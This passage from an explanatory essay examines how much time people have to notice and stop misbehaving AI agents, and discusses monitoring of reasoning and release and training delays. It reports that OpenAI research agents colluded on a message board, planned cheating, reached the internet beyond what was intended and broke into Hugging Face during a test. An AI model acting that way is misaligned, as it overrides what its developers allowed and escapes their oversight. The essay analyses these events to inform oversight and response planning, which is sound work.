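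The agents in July sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and often wrote openly in their reasoning about how they wanted to cheat. The first breach came about 54 hours after the main message board was created. Anyone who read the board on the first evening could have seen that agents were working together in ways OpenAI had not intended.

The most practical objection to relying on slow thought is that nobody read the model's reasoning in time. A company saves money and effort by not watching its experiments closely, and it may watch internal tests less closely than public products. OpenAI now plans to monitor its models' reasoning more widely. Monitoring will help only while the reasoning stays readable, so it would be less effective for designs with more opaque serial depth, meaning longer chains of computation without readable steps.

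The 54 hours also leave out earlier preparation. A model may bring habits or plans from training, and it can learn a lot while its developers use it internally. Agents left their first notes for one another on 12 May, during a training run. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the attack was trained while an earlier message board and a route to the internet were available. When its agents started a new board in July, they were repeating something that had already worked.

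People also have more time to intervene when an AI prepares inside a company's systems, if they recognise what it is doing. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet around 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach at Hugging Face. The agents gave this warning because they were experimenting in systems that OpenAI controlled, whereas a model that had planned everything silently during training would have given none.

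People can also have less time to intervene because faster inference can be bought. If writing took the same share of the agents' time as it does in office tasks, hardware like Ultrafast would cut the 54 hours to about ten, which is less time than many people spend away from work overnight. Running more copies can also shorten the search for a way in, since each copy can try a different one. Faster monitors would keep up with the extra text, but people would still take as long to respond to the alerts.

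### Attempts to create more time

Companies can also give people longer to prepare before a capable model reaches the public. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which its rules require stronger protection. It delayed the release and expanded safeguard testing. Days later, it gave selected security teams a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

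A staged release like this gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. The lead was short here because GPT-6 Astra was in public use by September. The defenders also had to prepare with a weaker model than Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the institute's hardest network, while Astra did so in every completed run.

Delaying a public release doesn't limit what a model might do inside the company. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To gain time to intervene in such cases, a developer has to slow its own training or internal use.

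Anthropic has begun to do both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

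In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of its length. A likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues while pretraining is delayed, so the later run can start with better methods. Other companies can also carry on as before.

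Postponing those capabilities by two or three days would be a small gain on its own, but Anthropic's security and alignment staff also get at least six more weeks to work before the new run starts. If they use the time to connect alerts, rehearse a shutdown or decide who may order one, people could respond days sooner. The forecast doesn't measure that benefit, and it is too early to know how large it will be.

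The 14-day wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. In July, OpenAI took 12 days after the creation of the main message board to find out what its agents had done, so a 14-day wait could have been just enough. However, Anthropic's rule applies to capabilities research, and the company would presumably test the model during the two weeks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so people would need to watch the model closely from the first day of the wait.
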